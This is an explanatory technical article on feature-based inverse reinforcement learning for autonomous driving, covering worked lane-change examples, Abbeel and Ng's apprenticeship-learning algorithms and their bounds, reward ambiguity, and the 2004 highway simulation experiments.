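# Feature-based inverse reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and the ambiguity of the reward function

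## Why a car's reward function is inferred from human driving

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer the goal behind recorded behaviour. In autonomous driving, the behaviour is a person's driving, and the goal is expressed as a reward function that scores each traffic situation. The driver presumably tries to achieve a high total score over time. Once the reward function is learned, a planning program can search for the driving that earns the highest total. Feature-based IRL assumes that the score is a weighted sum of a few measurable features, such as lane, speed, gap and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt), so learning a reward means finding one weight per feature.

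In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) addressed the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They had two uses in mind: teaching a machine a skill by example, and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. Driving researchers mostly need the first. But a reward function fitted to a human driver also describes what that driver is optimising, and this description can be wrong even when the resulting car drives well.

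### A lane change as a decision problem

A car is in the right lane of a motorway, stuck behind a long column of trucks. The left lane is faster, but another car is coming up in it. Once a second, the driver either stays or pulls out. The lane change has all the parts of a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of such problems.

The state s is everything about the present moment that affects what happens next: the car's lane and speed, the gap to the truck, and the position and speed of the approaching car. ("Markov" means that once the present state is known, earlier history doesn't help predict the next one.) The action a is to stay or to pull out. The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) give the chance of each next state. Suppose pulling out succeeds with probability 0.8, because the approaching driver leaves room. With probability 0.2, the driver closes the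 gap, and the car has to brake hard and drop back behind the truck. The reward R(s) is the score for one second in a state, which might be 0.23 behind the trucks, 0.33 in the left lane and −0.10 during the second of hard braking. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten seconds away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now.

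A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted total of reward that the policy collects from there on average:

V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … | s₀ = s, π ]

Staying behind the trucks for good is worth 0.23 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 2.3. Cruising in the left lane for good is worth 3.3. A failed attempt, after which the driver gives up and stays, is worth −0.10 + 0.9 × 2.3 = 1.97. So the value of pulling out now is

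0.23 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 3.3 + 0.2 × 1.97) = 2.96,

which beats 2.3, and the driver should go. This sum uses the Bellman equation, the workhorse of the field: the value of a state equals its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states that may follow.

The best action depends on the other driver as much as on the reward. If the chance of success is 0.2 instead of 0.8, the value of pulling out is only 2.24, and staying is better.

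Reinforcement learning derives a policy from a reward function. If the transition probabilities are known, a program can start with arbitrary values for all states and use the Bellman equation to replace each value with the best total that any action offers. It repeats this until the values converge, then uses them to find the best action in each state. If the probabilities are unknown, the program learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. IRL instead starts with recorded driving, called demonstrations, and looks for a reward function under which that driving makes sense. The literature calls the driver who supplies the demonstrations the expert, regardless of how well they drive.

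### The reward as a weighted sum

The three scores in the lane-change example did not have to come from nowhere. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the driver's reward the form

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s).

Here φ(s) is the list of k features of the state, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and w is the list of reward weights. A positive weight marks something the driver seeks and a negative weight something the driver avoids. Abbeel and Ng also require the absolute sizes of the weights to add up to no more than 1, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1. Four features and a set of illustrative weights reproduce the scores of the example:

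| Feature | Weight | Behind the trucks | In the left lane | Braking after a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, as a share of the limit | +0.4 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Short gap: 0 at two seconds or more, 1 at contact | −0.3 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Right lane: 1 if yes, 0 if no | +0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Jerk, as a share of a comfort limit | −0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Reward w·φ(s) | | 0.23 | 0.33 | −0.10 |

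For the left lane the arithmetic is 0.4 × 1.00 − 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0 − 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.33.

A feature can be any function of the measurements, so this form is less restrictive than it looks. The short-gap feature, for example, has a kink at two seconds. Features can also depend on the action as well as the state, with little change to the methods. An engineer still has to choose the features, deciding for instance that the gap matters and that it begins to matter at two seconds, because IRL learns only the weights. In return, the mathematics is easy, because a policy's value is the weighted sum of its feature expectations (the average discounted total of each feature under that policy). The first algorithms rely on this fact.

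Writing the weights down by hand is difficult because a small change in one can change what the car does. With the other three weights in the table fixed, pulling out still has the higher value when the right-lane weight is 0.15, but at 0.20 the car stays behind the trucks for good. A competent driver can say that they like to keep right when there is no downside, but nobody knows whether their weight for the right lane is 0.15 or 0.20 on a scale where speed has a weight of 0.4. This toy example has only four features, and a real planner that maximises a sum needs an exchange rate between every pair of things it counts. Driving lessons don't cover these rates, which include how many seconds of delay offset a slightly higher chance of a collision, how sharp a jolt is acceptable to save those seconds, and how hard the car may make a stranger brake in order to merge.

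Abbeel and Ng listed several things that matter in driving: a safe following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. They admitted that although they could drive, they did not believe they could confidently specify a reward for driving well. In practice, they wrote, engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. Their evidence was anecdotal, drawn from conversations with people in industry and their own work on robots. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in the robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, also give the difficulty of specifying a reward by hand as a reason for learning from demonstrations. They add that an optimiser can exploit a badly written reward in ways its designer never wanted. An optimiser that works correctly will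 make a car tailgate if the reward puts too much weight on speed and too little on following distance.

### Copying the driver or inferring the goal

A more direct way to use recorded driving is to copy it. Behaviour cloning fits a policy (today usually a neural network) to reproduce the expert's action in each recorded state. It requires only collecting the data and fitting the policy, without a reward function or a model of how traffic responds.

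The best-known weakness of behavioural cloning is drift. If the fitted policy steers a few centimetres too far to the left, the car is where the expert rarely drove. The demonstrations hold few examples of how to get back, so the next error is likely to be larger. Errors accumulate until the car is in situations that the data never contained. Statisticians call this mismatch between training situations and driving situations covariate shift. More data helps, but Kapse (2026) remarks in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* that it is close to impossible to include every driving scenario in training.

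Drift can be remedied without IRL, so it is not enough reason on its own to choose IRL. In the DAgger algorithm (short for dataset aggregation), the learned policy drives, and the expert then says what they would have done in each situation it reached. These answers are added to the data, and the policy is fitted again. After a few rounds, the data covers the situations the policy reaches. The expert must keep answering, however, which is easy in simulation but hard on a road.

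The stronger case for IRL is that a reward transfers to new conditions. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, distinguish learning how an expert acts from learning why. A policy is worked out for particular conditions, while a reward can be used to derive a new policy when conditions change. Gammelli and colleagues use the example of crossing a city quickly. A cloned policy may reproduce a right turn at a particular junction, which is no help at a junction the expert never visited. A reward learned from the same routes may put positive weight on fast roads and negative weight on stop signs, and those weights apply anywhere in the city. Abbeel and Ng observed that replaying an expert's trajectory cannot work on motorways, because the pattern of traffic is different each time.

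This is hoped for but not guaranteed, because the weights carry over only if the features capture what the driver cared about and the learning step correctly separates the influence of the driver's goals from that of circumstances. In the truck example, a driver who has exactly the weights in the table, but knows that people on this road seldom let anyone in, will stay in the right lane. An observer who believes that merging succeeds four times in five cannot explain this with those weights. With the other three fixed, the observer has to raise the weight for the right lane to about 0.19 or more, and a car with the new weights will then stay behind trucks even on roads where everyone makes room.

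### IRL among current planners

Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, searched the literature from January 2020 to August 2025, found 13,583 papers and kept 641. They sort learning-based planners into imitation learning, reinforcement learning and generative AI, and they place IRL in the first group, next to behaviour cloning and direct policy learning (methods like DAgger that query the expert during training). Their table of representative imitation-learning planners has 18 entries for behaviour cloning, 5 for direct policy learning and 15 for IRL. The IRL count is generous, because at least four of the 15 are variants of generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy directly against a program meant to distinguish its driving from the expert's, without recovering a reward that people can read. IRL has a smaller share of the wider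 field. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis treat it as a separate category and say that interest in it has fluctuated, and only 5 of the 31 works they review in depth are on IRL.

Commercial practice tends to favour behaviour cloning over IRL. Hu and colleagues report that behaviour cloning is widely used because carmakers and their suppliers can collect driving data on the scale it needs. They criticise IRL for unstable training, heavy computation, the large amount of data it needs and the ambiguity of the reward. They favour a rival approach, data-driven optimal control, which gives them a reason to stress the weaknesses of other methods, but none of these criticisms is unusual.

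Still, IRL fits the kind of planner that engineers already trust. Conventional trajectory planning, as Hu and colleagues describe it, minimises a cost function subject to the car's dynamics and the avoidance of collisions. A cost is a negative reward, so such a planner can use weights learned by IRL without changing its hard limits on collision. IRL can also capture personal driving style. Cars today offer a few fixed settings, such as "Sport" or "Eco", but some recent work in the review infers an individual's cost function instead. IRL also produces a small set of weights, perhaps four or ten, that people can inspect, debate and change, which a neural network that maps camera images to steering does not.

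### Two obstacles

The weights in the table are useful only if the data determines them, and in general it does not. Doubling every weight leaves every comparison between policies unchanged. Setting every weight to zero makes all policies tie, so any driving counts as optimal. These cases are easy to rule out by convention, but others are not. With the other weights fixed, any right-lane weight from zero up to about 0.19 leads to the same decision to pull out, so one demonstration of that decision cannot distinguish between them. Gammelli and colleagues call this reward ambiguity and consider it central to the subject.

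The other obstacle is that finding the weights requires a model of traffic. Most IRL algorithms repeatedly propose weights, work out the best policy under them, compare it with the expert's driving and adjust the weights. Working out the best policy requires knowing what would have happened if the car had braked later or merged sooner, but a recording contains only what did happen. The model has to supply the missing transition probabilities, and exact calculation soon becomes impractical, since six quantities with twenty possible values each already give 64 million states. Researchers therefore use simplified simulations, often a view from above in which vehicles are rectangles with exactly known positions. How these simulated vehicles react to a merging car affects which weights the algorithm finds.

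## How matching features recovers reward weights

Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm finds a policy whose feature totals match the driver's, and it produces reward weights in the process. Because the method is called inverse reinforcement learning, it is easy to miss that its guarantee covers only how well the policy performs, not the weights.

### Feature expectations

A policy's feature expectations, its average discounted total of each feature, form a list of k numbers:

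μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … | π ]

The average covers both the starting situations and the chance events in traffic. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the weights can move outside the average:

V(π) = E[ w·φ(s₀) + γ w·φ(s₁) + … | π ] = w·E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + … | π ] = w·μ(π)

In the truck example, a car that stays behind the trucks forever keeps its four features at 0.70, 0.50, 1 and 0. With γ = 0.9, the discounted total of a constant is ten times the constant, so μ = (7, 5, 10, 0). The weighted sum is 0.4 × 7 − 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 − 0.2 × 0 = 2.3, which matches the value from the Bellman equation.

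The weights do not appear in μ, so an engineer can estimate the expert's feature expectations without knowing what the expert wants. Given m recorded trajectories, the engineer adds up the discounted features along each one and takes the average:

μ̂_E = (1/m) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ⁽ⁱ⁾)

The sum in the definition is infinite, so a finite recording omits its tail, but the tail is small. At γ = 0.9, everything after the 44th step accounts for less than 1% of the largest possible total.

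### Why a close match is enough

Suppose some policy π̃ has feature expectations within a straight-line distance ε of the expert's. Under weights w, the two values differ by w·(μ(π̃) − μ_E). The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits this difference: the product w·x equals the length of w times the length of x times the cosine of the angle between them, and a cosine never exceeds 1. So

|w·μ(π̃) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖₂ × ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ 1 × ε = ε.

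Here ‖w‖₂ is the length of w. It is at most 1 because the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, and a vector's length never exceeds that sum.

The inequality holds for all such weights. Whether the driver cares mostly about speed or mostly about jolts, a car that closely matches the driver's totals for both features scores nearly the same as the driver. The engineer therefore doesn't need to know the driver's weights and can concentrate on bringing μ(π̃) close to μ_E.

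### The loop

No one can pick a policy with given feature expectations directly. What a planning program can do is find the best policy for a given reward, so the algorithm gets to the target through a series of rewards:

1. Estimate μ_E from the demonstrations. Pick any starting policy π₀ and compute μ(π₀), by simulation if necessary.
2. Find the weights that best separate the expert from every policy found so far.
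3. Stop if even these weights put the expert ahead by no more than ε.
4. Otherwise, find the best policy under these weights, compute its feature expectations, add it to the list and return to step 2.

In the max-margin version, step 2 is an optimisation over the weights w and a margin t:

maximise t
subject to w·μ_E ≥ w·μ(πⱼ) + t for every policy πⱼ found so far, and ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1

The solution is the reward under which the expert outperforms all the earlier policies by the widest margin. The limit on the length of w makes this a quadratic programme, the same one a support vector machine solves to separate two groups of points, here the expert and the earlier policies. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post from Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, treats the weights as a classifier that distinguishes the expert's driving from the learner's. Each new policy is an attempt to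 fool the current classifier, and the loop ends when no linear classifier can separate the two by more than ε.

When the loop ends, the engineer has a list of policies, and perhaps none of them is close to the expert. For any admissible weights, including the driver's own, at least one policy on the list is guaranteed to score no more than ε below the expert, but which one depends on the unknown weights. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a person look through the policies and choose an acceptable one.

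The engineer can instead mix the policies. Before each trip, the car draws one policy at random, with fixed probabilities, and follows it for the whole trip. If the car chooses π₁ with probability λ and π₂ otherwise, the mixture has feature expectations λμ(π₁) + (1 − λ)μ(π₂). By varying the probabilities, the engineer can reach every point in the convex hull of the policies' feature expectations, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. A second quadratic programme finds the point in this region nearest to μ_E, which lies within ε of μ_E once the loop has stopped. A mixture of at most k + 1 policies is always enough to reach that point.

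The projection method does without a quadratic-programme solver. It keeps one running mixture, μ̄, and draws a line from μ̄ to the newest policy μ_new. It then moves μ̄ to the point of that line closest to the expert:

α = (μ_new − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ_new − μ̄‖²
μ̄ ← μ̄ + α(μ_new − μ̄)

The next weights are the remaining difference between the expert's feature expectations and their current approximation, w = μ_E − μ̄, and the loop stops when this vector has length at most ε.

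### A worked example with two features

This example uses two features, the share of time the car spends in the right lane and the share it spends in collision. Each share is a feature expectation multiplied by 1 − γ, which turns the discounted total into an average between 0 and 1. The car has three policies: P0 = (0.2, 0.3), A = (1.0, 0.1) and B = (0.5, 0.0). The expert's shares are (0.75, 0.05). The collision figures are unrealistic, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow.

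The projection method starts at P0. The first weights are the expert's features minus P0's, (0.75 − 0.2, 0.05 − 0.3) = (0.55, −0.25), and their length, 0.604, is the distance from P0 to the expert. Under these weights, A is the best policy because it scores 0.55 × 1.0 − 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.525, while B scores 0.275 and P0 scores 0.035. The formula gives α = 0.49 / 0.68 = 0.72, so the running mixture moves 72% of the way from P0 to A, to (0.776, 0.156).

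This mixture keeps right slightly more than the expert does and still collides too often, so both new weights are negative (−0.026, −0.106). Its distance from the expert has fallen to 0.109. B now scores best, and moving the mixture 24% of the way towards B brings it to (0.711, 0.119), at a distance of 0.079. The mixture is now in the right lane less often than the expert, so the right-lane weight becomes positive again.

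| Round | Right-lane weight | Collision weight | Distance to expert | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.550 | −0.250 | 0.604 | A |
| 2 | −0.026 | −0.106 | 0.109 | B |
| 3 | +0.039 | −0.069 | 0.079 | A |
| 4 | −0.004 | −0.066 | 0.066 | B |

The driver's preference for the right lane did not change between rounds. The weights are search directions from the current mixture to the expert, so their signs flip whenever the mixture overshoots. None of the four rows plausibly describes the driver's values. With only these three policies available, the expert's driving is optimal if the penalty for a second in collision is five times the reward for a second in the right lane, because A, B and the expert then tie. It is also optimal if both weights are zero. The collision penalty is less than half the right-lane reward in round 1 and less than twice that reward in round 3.

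The max-margin version takes the same first two steps and then stops. The expert's features lie exactly halfway between those of A and B, so once both are on the list, an equal mixture of them matches the expert and the margin is zero. The match holds only on average, so a passenger would not find that the mixed car drives like the expert. The expert spends three quarters of the time in the right lane, while the mixed car follows A on half its trips, never leaving the right lane, and B on the other half, spending half its time in the right lane.

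*Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) gives a known formula for turning such a mixture into a single policy. In each state, that policy takes each action as often as the mixture as a whole does. It has the same feature expectations as the mixture, but it varies its driving within a trip.

### How many rounds

Abbeel and Ng's first theorem limits the number of rounds. For k features with values between 0 and 1, both versions stop after at most

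n = O( k / ((1−γ)²ε²) × log( k / ((1−γ)ε) ) )

rounds, where O(…) means "up to a constant factor". Their proof assumes for simplicity that some mixture of policies can match the estimate of μ_E exactly.

Let d be the distance from the running mixture to the expert. The new policy is the best one under w = μ_E − μ̄, so it lies at least as far along w as the expert. It may also lie to the side, by at most L = √k/(1−γ), the longest distance between any two possible points. In the worst case, it is exactly as far along w as the expert and L to the side. The line from the mixture to the new policy then passes the expert at a distance of d × L/√(L² + d²). Each round therefore multiplies the distance by at most L/√(L² + d²), which is below 1 as long as d is above ε.

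The factor can be very close to 1. With 15 features and a normalised error (1−γ)ε of 0.1, each round is guaranteed to remove only about 0.03% of the distance, and the explicit bound is about 11,000 rounds. Progress is much faster in practice. In the two-feature example, the first round removed 82% of the distance, and Abbeel and Ng stopped their driving runs after 30 rounds.

Later work explained the method's speed and improved on it. Zahavy and colleagues showed that the projection method is a case of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 procedure that minimises a convex function over a region by solving a series of linear problems. Here the function is half the squared distance to the expert, and each linear problem is to find the best policy for a given reward. Standard Frank-Wolfe theory gives a bound without the logarithm, which reduces the 11,000 rounds to about 6,000.

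The same connection explains the zigzag in the example. Frank-Wolfe converges fast when the target is well inside the region, but an expert who is optimal for some reward lies on the region's edge. Here the expert lies on the line between A and B, so the steps alternate between A and B while the probability of selecting the starting policy, P0, shrinks slowly. After two steps, P0 still has a 21% chance of being selected, though it spends 30% of its time in collision.

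Zahavy and colleagues' remedy is the away step, which takes probability from the worst policy in the mixture. They use it whenever it reduces the distance faster than adding a new policy would. In the example, an away step in round 3 would reduce the distance to 0.052 instead of 0.066 and the share of P0 to 13% instead of 18%. With away steps, the number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε). But the speed also depends on the shape of the region, and they leave open how to bound this dependence from the properties of the traffic model. Away steps had a clear advantage in both of their tests, a small grid and a simple highway simulator.

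It is slightly unclear which of the two original versions is faster, though the difference hardly matters to an engineer. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) reports that the max-margin version has the better theoretical rate and that the 2004 experiments also showed it to be faster. But Abbeel and Ng themselves reported that the two converged at similar rates in their 64-feature grid test, with the projection version doing slightly better.

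*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) made a larger gain for problems with many features. It replaced the geometric update with one that scales each weight up or down after every round, so the number of rounds grows with ln k instead of k ln k. At 15 features, its explicit formula and the 2004 bound both give about 11,000 rounds for the same normalised error. At 64 features, its formula gives about 17,000 rounds, compared with 56,000 for the 2004 bound.

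### How many demonstrations

So far μ_E has been known exactly. In practice it comes from m recorded trajectories, and Abbeel and Ng's second theorem gives a sufficient number. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy scores no more than ε below the expert under the true reward if

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² × ln(2k/δ).

The proof assigns half of the error to the gap that remains when the loop stops and half to the estimate of μ_E. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how much an average of independent samples differs from its true value, limits the error in each feature of that estimate.

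For 15 features, a normalised error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives 30/0.01 × ln(600), or about 19,200 trajectories. At 44 one-second steps each, that is about 235 hours of driving, which a fleet could record in a day. The trajectories also have to be independent and start from the same mix of situations, so 235 hours of one commuter's route would not meet these conditions.

The formula does not depend on the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy. A richer traffic model therefore makes planning harder but does not by itself increase m, the number of demonstrations required. Adding features increases m, and halving the allowed error quadruples it.

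The bound is also very conservative. In the grid test, a simulated agent moved around a 128 × 128 grid in which 30% of its moves failed and sent it in a random direction. The grid had 64 regions, each with its own feature, and only a few carried a reward. At the tolerance above, the formula requires about 100,000 trajectories. Abbeel and Ng found that their algorithm came close to the expert's performance with only a handful. An imitator that repeated the expert's action in states from the demonstrations and acted at random elsewhere needed far more. The algorithm needed even fewer trajectories when they specified which regions carried a reward. Their driving experiment used a single two-minute recording for each style.

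The estimate is conservative partly because it uses straight-line distance, which adds up the errors of all k features. Syed and Schapire instead bound the largest error in any single feature, so the number of trajectories they require, m, grows only with ln k. For 15 features, their formula gives about 11,500 trajectories. They believed the same analysis would apply to the projection method.

### What the guarantee covers

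Both theorems concern the score the policy earns under the driver's unknown reward. Neither proof requires the final weights to resemble that reward, and Abbeel and Ng say their algorithm does not necessarily recover it.

The final weights become less informative as the match improves. In the projection method, the weight vector is the remaining gap between the mixture and the expert, so it shrinks towards zero. When the gap is as small as the sampling error in μ̂_E, the vector's direction may reflect which trajectories happened to be recorded. In the max-margin version of the example, the best margin in the last programme is zero, and setting both weights to zero achieves it. Many other weights may fit the same driving equally well, and this algorithm has no rule for choosing the driver's among them.

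A policy that matches the expert's feature totals can't do much worse than the expert, but it also can't do much better. Arbital describes this as imitation, in which the method reproduces every quirk of the expert that shows up in the features. Syed and Schapire demonstrated this in a toy driving simulator with an expert who drove slowly and tried to hit other cars and leave the road. The expert had 2.23 collisions and 8.0 off-road events per second, and the projection method's policy had the same rates.

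Their own algorithm produced a car that drove at medium speed with no collisions and no off-road events. This was possible because they specified in advance that speed is good and that collisions and leaving the road are bad, which fixed the signs of the reward weights. The algorithm then looks for the policy with the largest advantage over the expert under the least favourable weights, and such a policy can outperform a bad expert on every feature. An engineer who is unsure of a sign can enter the feature twice, once with each sign. Doing this for every feature reduces the algorithm to imitating the expert.

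Matching also assumes that the learner can do what the expert does. Suppose the expert in the two-feature example had the same lane use but no collisions, (0.75, 0). No mixture of P0, A and B reaches that point, and the distance cannot fall below 0.049. That gap is small, but in other cases it can be large. Arbital describes a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the learning program cannot. The classifier may then learn the rule "whoever collects a star is human", and a program trained to try to collect stars may finish with very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score by playing differently. The program does badly in this case because it is trained to match a feature total it cannot reach, when the human's real aim was the score.

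Finally, the true reward may not be a weighted sum of the chosen features. Let R*(s) = w*·φ(s) + e(s), where e(s) is the part that the features don't capture, and let ē be its largest absolute size. Over a whole trip, the discounted sum of e(s) changes the car's value by at most ē/(1−γ), and the same bound holds for the expert. Their values can therefore differ by up to 2ē/(1−γ) even when their features match perfectly. This term also appears in Syed and Schapire's error analysis. Abbeel and Ng describe this as graceful degradation, since a small omission causes only a limited loss.

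How much harm a missing feature can do depends on γ. Suppose a driver dislikes being boxed in between two trucks, and the features leave out this penalty of 0.1 per second. Because the penalty can only lower the reward, the worst case is a car that is always boxed in and an expert who never is. At γ = 0.9, their values differ by 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.0, which is more than the 0.66 that separated pulling out from staying in the truck example. This extreme is unlikely, but the feature totals would not reveal it.

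### The cost of repeated planning

Nearly all the computing time in a round goes into finding the best policy for the current weights and calculating that policy's feature expectations. Thirty rounds require solving thirty full planning problems, and the engineer may never use any of the resulting policies except perhaps the last.

Each planning problem is routine if the traffic model has known transition probabilities and a modest number of states, but becomes difficult when the model is as large as the one with 64 million states. Ambainis and Lim (2025), in *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning*, analyse a version for ordinary computers whose time per round grows with the number of states multiplied by the number of actions. Their quantum version reduces the dependence on actions and features to a square root, but its time still grows in proportion to the number of states, which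 is the large number in traffic models.

For big problems, a program can find only approximately best policies, which limits how closely it can match the expert. In Ambainis and Lim's analysis, the smallest distance to the expert that the algorithm can guarantee is about the square root of the planner's error. If the planner falls short of the best value by 0.01 in each round, the match is guaranteed only to within about 0.1.

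The worst case is far slower when the program has to learn each policy by trial and error. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) prove that for some problems the number of trial steps grows as the number of actions raised to the power of the trip's length, even if the learner only has to come within half of the best possible value of the expert. With three actions and 20 steps, 3²⁰ is about 3.5 billion. They object to this approach because it turns the fairly easy problem of imitating someone into a long series of hard ones.

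Swamy and colleagues address this by also using the demonstrations to choose where the learner starts its practice. An expert's recording shows which situations a good driver gets into, so the learner can start from those situations and doesn't have to discover them. This reduces the practice needed per round from exponential to polynomial. However, small errors can compound with the square of the trip's length, much as they do in behavioural cloning, because a learner that always restarts from the expert's situations gets little practice at recovering from the ones it gets itself into. Swamy and colleagues therefore mix these starts with ordinary ones, and in simulated control tasks the mixture learned faster than standard IRL.

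*Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) removes the repeated planning. Its method keeps a single policy and a running estimate of that policy's feature expectations. At every update, it sets the weights to the difference between the expert's feature expectations and the policy's, as the projection method does, then improves the policy a little under those weights instead of solving for the best one. It also learns the features from data. With one demonstration per task and no record of the expert's actions, it scored 16% higher on average than competing methods on ten simulated control tasks.

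Jain and colleagues call the weight vector a witness, meaning the reward that most clearly shows the current difference between the learner and the expert. This term is more accurate than "recovered reward" and would fit the weights of the 2004 algorithm equally well.

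## The 2004 highway simulation and the weights it produced

Abbeel and Ng claimed no guarantee for the weights their algorithm ends with, but they published some. In their paper's second experiment, one of them drove a simulated car in five styles. The algorithm learned a policy for each style, and a table lists the weights that generated each policy. Abbeel and Ng remark that these weights "generally make intuitive sense", and most do. A few can't describe the driver, and the table contains enough figures to work out where those came from.

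### What the simulator contained

The simulator shows a three-lane motorway from above, with room to drive off the road on either side. The learner's car travels at a fixed 25 m/s (90 km/h), faster than every other car. Three of its five actions steer it smoothly into the left, middle or right lane. The other two take it off the road to the left or right, where it continues parallel to the traffic. Because the car can't slow down, even a careful driver sometimes has to leave the road to avoid a collision.

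The reward has 15 features. Five indicate the car's position: off the road on the left, in one of the three lanes, or off the road on the right. Exactly one of these equals 1 at any moment and the others equal 0. The other ten indicate the distance to the closest car in the same lane, rounded to a whole number of car lengths from −7 to +2, with one feature per value. A distance of 0 is a collision. Abbeel and Ng don't say which sign means "ahead", but it is presumably negative, since the car overtakes all the others and the range extends farther on the negative side.

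Seven car lengths are roughly 30 metres, while a two-second gap at 25 m/s is 50 metres, so these features can't represent the two-second rule from the truck example. They also omit speed, jerk and cars in neighbouring lanes. Collisions evidently have no physical effect, since in one demonstration the car stays in the middle lane at constant speed for two minutes even though it is in contact with slower cars for 7.2 seconds of that time. Abbeel and Ng don't say how the other cars move or whether they react to the learner.

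The simulation runs at ten steps per second. To find the best policy in each round, Abbeel and Ng solved a discretised version of the problem. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that driving simulators are attractive for IRL methods that need a traffic model because the simulator's dynamics are completely known.

Small purpose-built simulators like this became common. The one Syed and Schapire used in 2007 resembled the 2004 simulator but offered a choice of three speeds for the car. In a student poster, *Designed for Flexibility*, Gologorsky (2017) observed that IRL researchers build their own "toy" highways because general-purpose simulators are complex and hard to adapt. Gologorsky proposed a single flexible program instead and tested it by rebuilding the 2004 highway and two later ones.

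### Five styles, one demonstration each

Abbeel and Ng wanted to know whether the algorithm would copy a style whatever it was, so they included some terrible driving:

1. **Nice.** Avoid collisions above all. Otherwise prefer the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to leaving the road.
2. **Nasty.** Hit as many cars as possible.
3. **Right lane nice.** Keep to the right lane, but leave the road to avoid hitting cars there.
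4. **Right lane nasty.** Drive beside the road on the right, and come back onto it to hit cars in the right lane.
5. **Middle lane.** Stay in the middle lane and ignore all other cars, which means crashing into every car in that lane.

The driver demonstrated each style once, for two minutes, producing 1,200 samples per style. Abbeel and Ng then ran the algorithm for 30 rounds and chose one of the resulting policies by inspection. Kathy Ge's course slides on Abbeel and Ng show the human in a "training world" and the learned policy in a separate "testing world". The slides list the demonstration as one minute long, but the paper's numbers are consistent with two minutes.

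The table gives three of the styles. "Expert" and "learned" are feature expectations.

| Style | Row | Collision | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nice | Expert | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.1325 | 0.2033 | 0.5983 | 0.0658 |
| | Learned | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.0904 | 0.2287 | 0.6041 | 0.0764 |
| | Weight | −0.0767 | −0.0439 | +0.0077 | +0.0078 | +0.0318 | −0.0035 |
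| 2. Nasty | Expert | 0.1167 | 0.0000 | 0.0633 | 0.4667 | 0.4700 | 0.0000 |
| | Learned | 0.1332 | 0.0000 | 0.1045 | 0.3196 | 0.5759 | 0.0000 |
| | Weight | +0.2340 | −0.1098 | +0.0092 | +0.0487 | +0.0576 | −0.0056 |
| 5. Middle lane | Expert | 0.0600 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| | Learned | 0.0542 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| | Weight | +0.0094 | −0.0108 | −0.2765 | +0.8126 | −0.5099 | −0.0154 |

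The expert's figures are undiscounted shares of time. The nice driver's lane shares correspond to 159, 244, 718 and 79 samples, which add up to 1,200.

### How well the cars copied the driver

Abbeel and Ng report that the algorithm reproduced every style qualitatively, and they posted videos of the demonstrations and the learned driving online. The share of time the nice car spends in each lane is within about four percentage points of its teacher's. It touches another car in about one sample in 10,000, which is about a tenth of a second every 17 minutes. The middle-lane car never leaves its lane.

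The nasty car copies its driver less closely. It spends 32% of its time in the middle lane, compared with the driver's 47%, and is in collision 13.3% of the time, compared with the driver's 11.7%. It therefore follows the instruction to hit as many cars as possible better than the driver does. These differences don't contradict the theory, which guarantees a match for a mixture of policies, whereas this is a single policy that a person picked by eye.

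Nobody could score the human or the car on the highway, because the driver followed a description in words and there was no true reward to measure against. In their grid test, Abbeel and Ng had generated the reward themselves, so they could calculate how much of it the learner collected. The visual judgement is also fairly weak evidence, because the researchers drove the car, picked the most suitable of some 30 policies and judged the resemblance themselves, and they report no comparison by outsiders. The collision figures are more convincing, since the same procedure produced a car that was in collision 0.01% of the time from one demonstration and 13% of the time from another. Syed and Schapire later got a close match too. In their simulator, a fast driver indifferent to collisions had 1.1 collisions per second, and so did the projection method's policy.

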